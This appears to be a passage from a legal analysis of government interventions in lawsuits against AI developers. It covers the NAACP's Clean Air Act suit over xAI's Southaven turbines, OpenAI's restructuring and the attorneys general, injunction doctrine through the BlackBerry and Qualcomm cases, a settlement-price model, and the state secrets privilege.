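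The department's stated reasons for wanting to end the suit were partly military. Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), wrote in a declaration that Grok was one of only four leading proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three that could support critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. He credited Grok with helping American forces direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Operation Epic Fury, during the conflict with Iran.

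Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the armed forces use Grok, but weaker evidence that they need the Southaven turbines. In the passages the department quoted, he warned that a shortage of energy or spare computing power would hold back future deployment and upgrades, but he did not describe an operation that runs from Colossus 2. He said two other models can also work on the classified networks. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote in a supporting letter that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

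The motion also contained an apparent mistake. The department filed it in the name of the United States, but Congress gave the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator. According to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, the EPA said the day after the filing that it was not a party and referred questions to the Justice Department. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the department told the court that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion. According to Earthjustice's case page, the EPA itself had ruled that such turbines need permits before they can run. If so, Zeldin was supporting an effort to end a suit based on his own agency's reading of the law.

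### Judge Brown's rulings

In August Brown told the parties by telephone that she intended to deny the dismissal. On 18 September, without waiting for a written order, the department appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. It argued that her delay amounted to a "constructive denial" and asked the court to pause the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), xAI supported the pause in a filing on 12 October, telling the judges that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The Fifth Circuit refused because Brown had not yet ruled.

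The judge ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it (docket 3:26-cv-00074, ECF 135). "What the United States can and cannot do after intervention, however, is another matter," she wrote, in a passage that the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She held that Congress had meant people to be able to sue when regulators decline to act "for whatever reason", and had specified how the government could preclude a citizen suit, by starting its own civil case and pursuing it diligently.

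*Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Brown also called the national security rationale irrelevant to the motion. The department itself had argued that judges may not review the government's reasons for dropping an enforcement case, and that its reasons therefore did not "dictate" her decision. She agreed that the outcome depended on whether the power to dismiss existed, and decided that it did not. She therefore did not need to consider how badly the armed forces needed Grok, and her order leaves open how much weight or deference a court would give Stanley's declaration when considering an injunction.

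Brown called the September appeal premature and gave the government until 23 October to file a pleading if it wanted to take part. The department had joined as a plaintiff but did not want to accuse xAI of anything, so on the last day it filed a crossclaim (a claim against a party on the same side) against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the citizen suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States" and to award the department its costs. In June the department had described Grok's development as innovation that "supports" military operations. In October, citing the same declaration, it called the development "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" those operations.

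The crossclaim repeats an argument that Brown had rejected four days earlier. But it gives the department its own claim, so the department can eventually challenge the ruling on it, though it may have to wait for a final judgment like any other party.

A week later, on 30 October, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view did not bind her, even though the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she also found that the NAACP had the right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits violate neither Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, nor the rule against handing government power to private people.

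The case can now go forward, but Brown has not found that xAI broke the law, and Earthjustice's case page lists no ruling after 30 October. The NAACP was still waiting for a decision on its May request for an injunction when the government filed its crossclaim. The department has lost every important ruling except the one that let it join, yet the turbines have kept running. Mississippi recently allowed xAI to keep some of them for another five months because the permanent turbines, which have permits, are late. If the permanent turbines arrive before Brown decides on an injunction, the request for a shutdown may matter much less, and the dispute would mostly be about penalties. The government caused some of the delay, because Brown set the early timetable around its possible intervention, but it is hard to tell how much sooner she would otherwise have decided.

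Several conditions that might lead a government to intervene were present in this case. The injunction would have cut power to a service that the armed forces use, and only two other models had the same clearance. But the department's May notice, as Wittenberg described it, was about promoting AI infrastructure, and the detailed military case came a month later. Musk also had access to the president. A motion to protect a data centre whose owner had neither a military contract nor access to the president would help to distinguish between these explanations.

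### Whether only the president can enforce public law

The department's constitutional argument starts from Article II, which gives the executive power to the president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. That power includes choosing whom to prosecute and whom to leave alone. If a private group can sue anyway and win fines for the Treasury, it can override the president's decision not to prosecute. Justice Antonin Scalia made this argument in his 2000 dissent in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, calling such a plaintiff a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

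Several judges who may matter to the appeal share this concern. In 2024, in a Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit wrote that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role as prosecutor, and seven colleagues joined her. Seven other judges disagreed, but partly because the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one. The department therefore has a better chance in the Fifth Circuit than its losses before Brown suggest.

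The government asked Brown to avoid the constitutional question by reading a right of dismissal into the Act. It did not ask her to strike down the citizen-suit provision. Judges may read a statute this way when it has two plausible readings and one would raise serious constitutional doubts. Brown held that neither condition was met, because she found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" that gave the government this right and did not share its constitutional doubts.

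The disagreement is about what a penalty is for. Scalia saw it as a public fine that a private person had no right to collect. The majority in *Laidlaw* held that a penalty also protects the plaintiff, because a polluter who has to pay is less likely to pollute again. Brown followed the same reasoning on 30 October when she wrote that citizen plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf, in their own name". On this view, the NAACP is protecting its members' air, and where the money goes doesn't make it a prosecutor. The department conceded that *Laidlaw* binds Brown but reserved the right to argue on appeal that it was wrongly decided.

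Even if Scalia was right about fines, that would not by itself defeat the NAACP's request for an injunction, because neighbours were asking courts to stop nuisances long before the EPA existed. The department replied that if the Act contains a right of dismissal, that right covers the entire case. But a judge troubled only by the fines could strike them out and let the rest continue. The department's argument is therefore weakest against the injunction, which is the part of the case that threatens Grok's power supply.

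The department's appeal to enforcement discretion has a similar weakness. It cited *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 decision that generally stops courts from reviewing an agency's refusal to act, but the NAACP has not asked Brown to make the EPA act. The president can choose not to enforce the law against xAI, and the government can explain in court why an injunction would do harm, but it cannot veto the NAACP's lawsuit.

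There is disagreement about how far the theory would spread if it succeeded. E&E News' *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* reports an expectation that it would extend to antitrust and civil rights laws. The department denied this in its motion, reasoning that plaintiffs under those laws usually seek something for themselves, such as damages or back pay. The theory is more likely to reach the other environmental statutes. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, says the same logic could apply to the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, among others.

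### Why the power to dismiss fraud suits did not carry over

The government can already end a private plaintiff's case in one area, suits under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep a share of the proceeds. Relators are often whistleblowers.

Jesse Polansky, a doctor, brought such a suit against Executive Health Resources, which he accused of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government at first left him to run the case. Years later, it decided that the demands for documents and testimony would cost it more than the suit was worth, and it moved to dismiss. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against him. It held that the government may intervene late and then dismiss. A judge should almost always agree if the government gives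 a reasonable account of the costs and benefits, even when the relator has a credible case for continuing.

The department's plan for Southaven copied that sequence, but the two kinds of lawsuit differ in ways that matter:

| | Fraud suit under the False Claims Act | Citizen suit under the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name | The government's | The plaintiff's own |
| Who suffered the harm | The government, which lost money | People who breathe the air |
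| Who receives the money | The government, with a share for the relator | The Treasury, apart from up to $100,000 for environmental projects |
| How the government can stop it | An express power to dismiss | Its own enforcement case, diligently pursued |

The last row is the most important. In *Polansky* the justices disagreed about when the government could use a power that Congress had plainly granted, but the Clean Air Act contains no such power. Beveridge & Diamond described the department as seeking an "implied authority" analogous to the express one. The difference in harm also helps the NAACP. A fraud victim who drops a lawsuit because it costs too much gives up his own money, whereas the government would be giving up clean air on behalf of people who want to sue for it. Only the destination of the money favours the department, and *Laidlaw* has settled that point for now.

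In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment close to what the department wanted. It would have let the EPA's administrator join a citizen suit, take over the claims for penalties and end the citizen's part in them. Brown put little weight on the vote, which she thought showed at most that some members of that Congress believed the administrator lacked the power. That seems right, since members vote down amendments for many reasons and the wording of the Act is better evidence. The amendment also dealt with penalties, so even its supporters were not proposing to let the EPA cancel a request for an injunction.

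The comparison with fraud does leave the department one good argument. The Fifth Circuit upheld whistleblower fraud suits in 2001 partly because the government keeps so much control over them. The government has less control over citizen suits, so they should be harder to defend under Article II. But the natural conclusion would be that the citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional, and the department did not ask Brown to hold that. The fraud suits are not entirely safe either. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned them in his *Polansky* dissent, and defendants have since raised the same objection, so far with mixed prospects. One judge rejected the challenge in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects PPP False Claims Act Suit, Article II Challenge* (2025).

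### Charities and the state attorneys general

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors misuse its money, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to do so. State attorneys general therefore guard charitable assets for the public. OpenAI answered to two of them, in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and in California, where it is based.

Musk asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit, but Bonta's office refused in a letter dated 14 April 2025. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how the suit served the state's public interest, and thought Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of the company. His lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood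 the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it stayed a nonprofit.

The refusal left Musk without the attorney general's legal advantages. Musk later lost at trial on the three-year time limit, but section 12596 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to bring a claim over charitable property. OpenAI was less than ten years old when Bonta wrote his letter, so a claim by the state could have covered the company's whole history. Bonta could also easily have shown that he was entitled to sue for the charity, a point on which Musk lost several claims. Bonta might still have lost, but a court would probably have had to decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity, which the judge and jury in Musk's case never did.

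Bonta did not need the lawsuit to influence OpenAI. The company wanted his approval for its restructuring, and it had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. As a co-plaintiff he would have had to prove a breach and then persuade a judge to choose his remedy. As a regulator he could negotiate with a company that was short of time. In October 2025 he signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection. The main terms were:

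- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors, and received a stake of about 26%.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can stop the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board.
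- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general about significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

Some of the states' terms resemble the safety order that Musk sought in April 2026, but they leave supervision of the company to two elected officials and their successors. A member of the public who thinks these officials have become too lenient has no obvious way to take over from them. Had Musk won, Judge Gonzalez Rogers would also have had to consider undoing a restructuring that the officials responsible for protecting the charity had shaped in nearly a year of talks with OpenAI. The company could have cited their approval as a reason to leave the restructuring in place.

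Government inaction affects a charity dispute much more than a pollution case. The EPA's inaction in Southaven did not stop the NAACP, because Congress had given neighbours their own right to sue, which is why the Justice Department had to ask for a veto. Charity law gives the public no comparable right. Musk could bring a claim about his own donations, but when Bonta declined to join him, nobody else in the case had clear authority to speak for the charity.

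## Changing the remedy and the price of settlement

A government can leave the court to decide who broke the law and argue only about the remedy. The U.S. Department of Justice did this in May 2019, after the trial but before the ruling in an antitrust case against Qualcomm, which designs the chips that connect phones to mobile networks. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2019), the department took no position on whether Qualcomm had broken the law. It asked that, if the judge found a violation, she hold a separate hearing on the remedy and do "as little injury as possible" to other public policies.

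A filing of this kind lets the government avoid defending a company's conduct, which may be indefensible. It can also affect a settlement, because the parties negotiate based on what they expect the judge to order.

### The test for an injunction

American courts normally compensate a winning plaintiff with money. A plaintiff who wants an injunction has to justify it, and the leading modern statement of what that takes comes from a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange held a patent on a kind of online marketplace. It won a jury verdict against eBay and then asked for an order to stop the infringement. The appeals court for patent cases had a general rule that the winner should get such an order except in unusual circumstances. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. Justice Clarence Thomas, in the opinion that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual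 property, reproduces, required the plaintiff to show four things:

1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies would not make up for that injury.
3. The balance of hardships between plaintiff and defendant justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, but Thomas held that this right is separate from the remedy for violating it. He noted that the Court treats copyright the same way, so the authors and newspapers suing OpenAI would not automatically get an injunction if they won. But he also rejected the trial judge's assumption that a company willing to license its patents can never suffer irreparable injury.

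The justices agreed on the test but not on how often plaintiffs should pass it. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that since the early nineteenth century courts had granted injunctions in the vast majority of cases that patent holders won, because it is hard to protect a right to exclude with money alone. Justice Anthony Kennedy replied that some companies now bought patents mainly to collect fees, and could use the threat of an injunction as "a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". He thought damages may well be enough when the patent covers only a small part of a product. His concern applies fairly well to AI, because a model is trained on millions of works, and an order to withdraw it over a few of them would cost the developer far more than those works are worth.

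The test for a preliminary injunction is similar, except that the plaintiff has not yet won and must show that it probably will. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) added that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy for training with sonar off southern California without first preparing a full environmental impact statement. The lower courts let the training continue under restrictions. The Navy challenged two of these, which required it to switch the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power in certain water conditions. The Navy's own limit was 200 yards, so the new zone covered more than 100 times the area. Senior officers explained how each restriction would prevent realistic training against submarines, and the Court lifted both.

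Courts usually consider national security under the fourth part of the test, the public interest. In *Winter* the Navy was the defendant, so the burden on its training also counted as a hardship. In a private dispute the third part compares only the plaintiff's hardship with the defendant's, so a government that has not joined the case has to present its own difficulties as the public's. Roberts wrote that judges should defer to the professional judgment of military officers, but also that military interests "do not always trump other considerations".

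He then made a point about permanent injunctions that may be more useful in AI cases. The groups' legal complaint was that the Navy had not prepared a document. A court could order the Navy to prepare it, or declare that the law required it, without stopping the training. A government that wants to protect an AI developer can likewise ask the judge for an order that corrects the violation and leaves the service running.

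### Protecting the government's BlackBerrys

Research In Motion (RIM), a Canadian company, made the BlackBerry, a handheld email device that many American officials carried. NTP, a Virginia company that held patents on wireless email and sold no products, sued RIM in 2001, and a jury found that RIM had infringed. In 2003 Judge James Spencer ordered RIM to stop selling BlackBerrys and to end their use in the United States, but he suspended the order during the appeal. The appeals court upheld part of the verdict and sent the order back to him to reconsider. In January 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear RIM's case, so Spencer had to decide again whether to shut the service down.

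The Justice Department first filed a statement of interest in November 2005, four years into the lawsuit. The federal government had as many as 200,000 BlackBerry users, according to Fox News' *U.S. Jumps Into BlackBerry Patent Battle*. The department wanted any injunction to include "some mechanism" to keep those users' devices working. No single agency bought the devices, so every part of the government, including Congress and the courts, would have to list its own users. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the department asked for 90 days to compile the list.

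NTP did not want to fight the government and proposed exempting its workers from any injunction. RIM answered that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep the service running for some customers and not others. On 1 February 2006 the department told Spencer that he should not issue an injunction until someone had explained how the exemption would work. Nobel (2006) reported in *Judge Denies U.S. Request to Be an Active Party in BlackBerry Case* that Spencer would not let the government gather evidence or hold its own hearing. He did allow it to speak about the injunction on 24 February.

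The most detailed account of that hearing comes from one of RIM's lawyers, Lawrence Ebner, in *The BlackBerry Case*. The exempt users would have included state and local officials, federal contractors and emergency workers. Ebner estimated that they numbered more than a million and accounted for perhaps a third of American BlackBerry use. He had a reason to favor a high number, since a long list of exempt users made an injunction look unworkable. NTP suggested starting with the law firms and large companies that RIM named as customers on its website. Spencer told the parties that they should have settled, and said that if he ordered an injunction he would make sure the government's needs were met.

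RIM and NTP settled a week later, on 3 March. RIM paid $612.5 million in a single payment for a licence that let it stay in business, according to NTP's law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding. By then the Patent Office had rejected all the patent claims at issue, though NTP could still appeal. RIM paid anyway because Spencer would not wait for the Patent Office and could have issued an injunction at any time.

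Ten weeks after the settlement, the Supreme Court decided *eBay*. Ebner argues that Spencer should have waited for the decision, and that NTP could not have passed its test for an injunction. Ebner is a lawyer defending his client, but the first cases decided under *eBay* make his argument believable. In June 2006, for example, a Texas judge refused to stop Microsoft from selling versions of Windows and Office that infringed another company's patents. A jury had awarded that company $115 million. The judge based his refusal partly on the public's "undisputed and enormous reliance on these products" and, in Ebner's account, did not rely on national security.

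### Section 1498: compensation in place of an injunction

The Justice Department also told Spencer that he had no power to stop the government's own use of BlackBerrys. Under 28 U.S.C. section 1498, a patent owner whose invention the federal government uses without a licence can sue only the United States, only in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for compensation. Much as in the compulsory purchase of land, the government may take what it needs, and the owner cannot refuse but is entitled to a reasonable price.

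The section also covers contractors and anyone else who uses the invention for the government and with its authorisation or consent. If a private company meets both conditions, the patent owner's claim against it becomes a claim against the Treasury. Subsection (b) applies almost the same rule to copyright.

For an AI developer, this defence could be strong but narrow. If a company copied protected manuals to train a model for the Defense Department, and its contract authorised the copying, the publisher could not get an injunction against that copying or training. The defence would not cover the company's consumer chatbot, because the company sells it to the public on its own account.

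In its 2026 copyright brief supporting OpenAI, the U.S. Department of Justice did not argue that the government had authorised the disputed activities or that they were for its benefit, which kept section 1498 out of the case. The claims therefore stay in New York, OpenAI and Microsoft would still be the ones to pay, and Judge Stein could still order an injunction.

The department probably had good reasons to avoid section 1498. OpenAI trained its models for a general market, so it would be hard to argue that it was working for the government. Winning that argument would also have been expensive, because subsection (b) entitles a copyright owner to at least the minimum statutory damages, normally $750 a work. For the news publishers' 10.8 million works alone, the bill could in principle reach $8.1 billion. The real figure might be much lower, because a court can treat a collection of articles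 as one work and many works may not qualify.

If Stein rules against OpenAI, the department can return at the remedy stage and oppose an injunction as contrary to the public interest. Its national security arguments would fit better there than under fair use.

### Qualcomm and the 5G argument

The FTC, a federal agency, brought the case against Qualcomm, so it was public enforcement rather than a private dispute. It is still a useful precedent because defence officials opposed an injunction, arguing that it would weaken a company they relied on.

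Qualcomm sold chips and licensed patents that every modern phone needs. It refused to sell chips to phone makers that had not bought a patent licence, and refused to license rival chip makers at all. The FTC sued in January 2017. On 21 May 2019, after a ten-day trial without a jury, Judge Lucy Koh found that these practices violated antitrust law. She ordered Qualcomm to license its rivals and renegotiate its contracts with phone makers around the world. She did not hold the separate hearing on remedies that the Justice Department had requested less than three weeks earlier.

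Qualcomm appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit for a partial stay, which would suspend parts of the injunction during the appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the company in its *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019). The department had previously addressed only the remedy, but it now also argued that Koh had been wrong about the law. It attached sworn declarations from Ellen Lord, the defence under secretary responsible for buying weapons and equipment, and Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer.

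Lord called Qualcomm a trusted supplier with classified contracts, and said its role in 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, would be impossible to replace in the short term. Most of her argument was about future harm and depended on several steps. She argued that the injunction might reduce Qualcomm's licensing revenue, and that Qualcomm would then spend less on research and have less influence over the technical standards for 5G. Chinese companies such as Huawei would fill the gap, and China could use its position in the networks for espionage. Everett made a similar argument about the systems that protect nuclear and energy sites.

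The FTC (2019) disputed the early steps of the argument. Koh's order let Qualcomm charge fair value for its patents, so complying need not have been financially disastrous. From 2015 to 2017, the company had spent $16.2 billion on research but $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks, which suggests that it could have absorbed some loss of revenue without cutting research. The FTC contrasted the declarations with those in *Winter*, where officers had explained how particular restrictions would impair particular exercises. It also argued that if any loss of profit counted as a threat to national security, Qualcomm would in effect be immune from antitrust law, and only Congress can grant that immunity.

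These are good objections, and Lord did not estimate how much revenue Qualcomm would lose or how much research that money paid for. But part of her argument is hard to answer with figures. Companies were setting the 5G standards at the time, and a later victory on appeal would not have let Qualcomm influence decisions already made.

The appeals court granted the stay on 23 August. In the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019), three judges gave three main reasons:

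- Qualcomm had raised serious questions about whether antitrust law required it to license its rivals, and the government's two antitrust agencies disagreed about this.
- Qualcomm could not easily undo large numbers of new contracts if it later won.
- The government was "divided" about the public interest. The defence and energy departments said that the injunction threatened national security, and the Justice Department said that it would hurt consumers.

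The judges reported the security claim without deciding whether it was true. They used it as evidence that the FTC did not speak for the whole government, which mattered because courts usually treat a government plaintiff's interest as the public interest. The first two reasons already favoured Qualcomm, so it might have won the stay without Lord and Everett.

A year later a different panel threw out the entire injunction. Callahan (2020), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*, wrote for the court that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its competitors and that its fees did not favour its own chips over theirs. If Qualcomm had broken promises to license its patents on fair terms, the remedy lay in contract or tort law. The security declarations may have helped Qualcomm avoid a year of forced renegotiation, but they do not explain why it won, because the decision rested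 on antitrust law.

A similar filing might have more influence in a private dispute. Courts do not presume that a private plaintiff represents the public, and the plaintiff will seldom have officials to contradict the Defense Department. It can still point to gaps in the evidence, as the FTC did, but it may not know enough about military systems to find them.

### A hypothetical order undoing OpenAI's restructuring

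If Musk had sued in time and Judge Gonzalez Rogers had found a breach of charitable trust, she would have had to decide whether to grant his request to undo the restructuring. State law would have supplied some of the rules for a charitable claim, but the four-part test is a reasonable guide to what she would have had to consider.

Musk would have had a serious argument on the first two parts. When a charity set up to control a technology for the public's benefit gives up that control, it loses something that money does not replace. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point to The Obsolete Newsletter in 2025, when OpenAI still planned for the nonprofit to give up control. But in the final deal the nonprofit kept control of the for-profit company's board, so the remaining injury would be smaller and partly financial. Musk's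 own expert had also calculated the gains at up to $134 billion, which makes it harder to argue that money would be an inadequate remedy.

The third part, the balance of hardships, changed between 2025 and 2026. When the judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025, she wrote that if a trust existed and OpenAI had breached it, the balance "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". She saw "no inequity in an injunction that seeks to preserve the status quo". An injunction at that time would have stopped OpenAI from changing its structure. After the restructuring in October 2025, restoring the old structure would have required her to take apart a working company in which innocent investors and employees had accepted shares. Musk's delay in suing would have counted against him here as well.

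The possible loss of funding would have been another hardship. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could ask for their $6.6 billion back if the company had not converted within two years. An order reversing the conversion might have revived that right or led to a dispute over it, although OpenAI could have tried to renegotiate.

The judge would have had two sets of officials to consider when weighing the public interest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charities, had already approved the restructuring. The federal government could have added a filing about defence. To be persuasive, it would have needed to name a government system that ran on OpenAI's models and explain how the order would interrupt it. That would have been difficult, because changing who owns the shares does not stop the models from running. The government would probably have had to argue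 that OpenAI would raise less money, train weaker models and fall behind foreign competitors. Lord makes the same argument about Qualcomm and 5G, and it has the same weaknesses here. The Southaven turbines, which power Grok's data centre, are a much clearer case.

The judge could also have chosen a less drastic remedy, such as ordering the founders to return their personal gains, giving the nonprofit a larger stake, or strengthening its safety committee. *Winter* supports this approach, because each of these would address the breach without dismantling the company. Even if the federal government had stayed silent, she would probably have refused to undo the restructuring completely, mainly because of the investors and because the states had approved it. A federal filing would have mattered more if she had been undecided.

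### How a filing changes the price of settlement

Most lawsuits settle, and even an unlikely injunction can dominate the negotiations if it would cost the defendant enough. In a simple model with invented numbers, a plaintiff sues an AI developer and has a 30% chance of winning. If it wins, it will receive $2 billion in damages, and there is a 50% chance that the judge will also order an injunction. The injunction would cost the developer $40 billion but is worth nothing in itself to the plaintiff. Each side would spend $0.1 billion on a trial.

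The plaintiff's expected damages are 30% of $2 billion, or $0.6 billion. Subtracting $0.1 billion in trial costs leaves $0.5 billion, so it should accept any settlement above that. The developer expects to lose the same $0.6 billion in damages and $0.1 billion in costs, but it also risks an injunction. The chance that it loses and then faces an injunction is 30% × 50%, or 15%, which adds an expected loss of 15% of $40 billion, or $6 billion. The developer should therefore pay up to $6.7 billion to avoid a trial. If the two sides settle at the midpoint, the developer pays $3.6 billion.

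Now suppose the government files a statement about the remedy, and both sides conclude that the chance of an injunction after a finding of liability has fallen to 10%.

| Billions of dollars | 50% chance of an injunction | 10% chance of an injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages (30% × 2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Least the plaintiff will accept (0.6 − 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Developer's expected loss from the injunction | 30% × 50% × 40 = 6.0 | 30% × 10% × 40 = 1.2 |
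| Most the developer will pay | 0.6 + 6.0 + 0.1 = 6.7 | 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Midpoint | (0.5 + 6.7) ÷ 2 = 3.6 | (0.5 + 1.9) ÷ 2 = 1.2 |

The filing saves the developer $2.4 billion, although the government has not disputed the plaintiff's claim and the expected damages are unchanged. Each percentage point cut from the chance of an injunction saves it $60 million. A developer would have good reason to lobby for such a filing even if it expected the filing to influence the judge only slightly.

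Whether the change is fair depends on whether the original price was fair. Without the risk of an injunction, the midpoint would be $0.6 billion, equal to the expected damages, so the other $3 billion comes entirely from that risk. Kennedy would probably call much of it undue leverage. But if the plaintiff has a right to refuse, as a copyright owner normally does, the extra money can also be seen as the price of its consent. On that view, the government has reduced the price without paying anything, whereas Section 1498 requires it to compensate the owner.

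In the model, an injunction stays in force once ordered, but the developer could offer to pay the plaintiff to give it up. If the two sides split the $40 billion equally, the plaintiff could expect $20 billion from an injunction, and the least it would accept before trial rises from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The most the developer would pay falls to $3.7 billion. The midpoint is still $3.6 billion and still drops to $1.2 billion after the filing, so this omission affects the width of the range but not the main result.

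More importantly, some plaintiffs want the injunction itself. If the plaintiff is a competitor that would gain $10 billion from the developer's shutdown, the filing lowers the midpoint from $4.35 billion to $1.35 billion, costing the plaintiff $3 billion. The NAACP might not accept any payment in place of cleaner air. If a plaintiff values an injunction more than the developer would lose from it, the two will not settle on these terms.

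The model also leaves out disagreement about the odds, fear of a very large loss, the cost of delay, and payments for future use that a court might order in place of an injunction. It holds the chance of liability at 30%, but a judge who knows she can choose a mild remedy may be more willing to find against the developer. If that chance rose to 40% after the filing, the midpoint would be $1.6 billion instead of $1.2 billion. The fall from 50% to 10% is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how far a government filing changes what litigants expect, and confidential settlements make this hard to measure.

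In the BlackBerry case, the settlement price rose, whereas the model predicts a fall. UPI's *Networking* (2005) reported that RIM and NTP had reached a $450 million deal in March 2005, which collapsed three months later in a dispute over its terms. The final price, agreed after two government filings, was 36% higher. The filings may still have helped RIM, since it lost its last appeal between the two deals and might otherwise have paid even more.

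The government had also asked for less than the model assumes. It wanted an exemption for its own users, which would have left most of RIM's customers subject to the injunction. In the model, an exemption that protected a third of the developer's business would reduce the cost of the injunction from $40 billion to about $26.7 billion, and the midpoint from $3.6 billion to $2.6 billion. RIM's best hope was that Spencer would find the exemption unworkable and refuse the injunction, but RIM settled before he decided.

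## National-security claims in court: secret evidence and judicial deference

The officials who defended Qualcomm's licensing business, and the one who described how the armed forces use Grok, gave their evidence openly, so the other side could challenge it. A government can instead tell a judge that the relevant facts are too dangerous to disclose, and the judge must then decide whether the lawsuit can continue without them. When officials do explain themselves, the judge must decide how far to accept what they say. American courts handle secret evidence through the state secrets privilege, and officials' judgments about security through a looser practice called deference.

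### How the state secrets privilege works

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The government refused to show it even to the judge, who therefore treated negligence as established. The Supreme Court reversed that result in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), and courts still follow the steps it laid down:

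1. The government must claim the privilege. A private company can neither claim it nor waive it, so in a private dispute the government usually joins the case to do so.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after considering the matter personally. A 2009 Justice Department policy added a further check, the Attorney General's approval.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder she should look. She may read it in private, but she should not insist on that if the circumstances already satisfy her.
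4. If she accepts the claim, the evidence leaves the case. She cannot weigh a party's need for it against the danger of disclosure, however great the need.

No judge read the accident report in *Reynolds*. In 2000 the daughter of one of the men killed found a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment. An appeals court refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details of the bomber itself might have seemed sensitive in the early 1950s. The episode is still a good argument for judges to read the documents, since officials can be wrong about what a file contains or have reasons to hide it.

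A successful claim of the state secrets privilege can have three results. In the mildest, the case goes on without the secret evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of men killed in a military plane crash could still question the surviving crew, and they eventually settled. In the second, a party loses one claim or defence because it cannot prove it without the secret material. In the third, the case ends because any trial would risk exposing the secret. That happened in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), in which five men sued a Boeing subsidiary for allegedly arranging the flights that took them to secret CIA detention. The government joined the case to claim the privilege, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by six votes to five.

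### The privilege between private parties

Crater, a small company with rights to a device for joining fibre-optic cables underwater, sued the telecoms manufacturer Lucent in 1998 for patent infringement, theft of trade secrets and breach of contract. The patent claim failed under section 1498 because Lucent had made the devices for the government. The government then claimed the state-secrets privilege over information about its own use of them, and the trial judge dismissed the remaining claims. In 2005 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, accepted the privilege but reversed the dismissal. The trial judge had not established exactly what Crater's trade secrets were, so he could not yet know whether the case could be decided without the privileged material.

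In *Restis v. United Against Nuclear Iran* (2015), Victor Restis, a Greek shipowner, sued an American advocacy group for defamation after it accused him of doing business with Iran in breach of sanctions. The government intervened, claimed the state secrets privilege and asked for dismissal. It would not say publicly which agency's secrets were involved or how they related to a private group. Judge Edgardo Ramos of the federal court in New York read the secret declarations and dismissed the case, acknowledging that Restis would not get his day in court and could not learn why.

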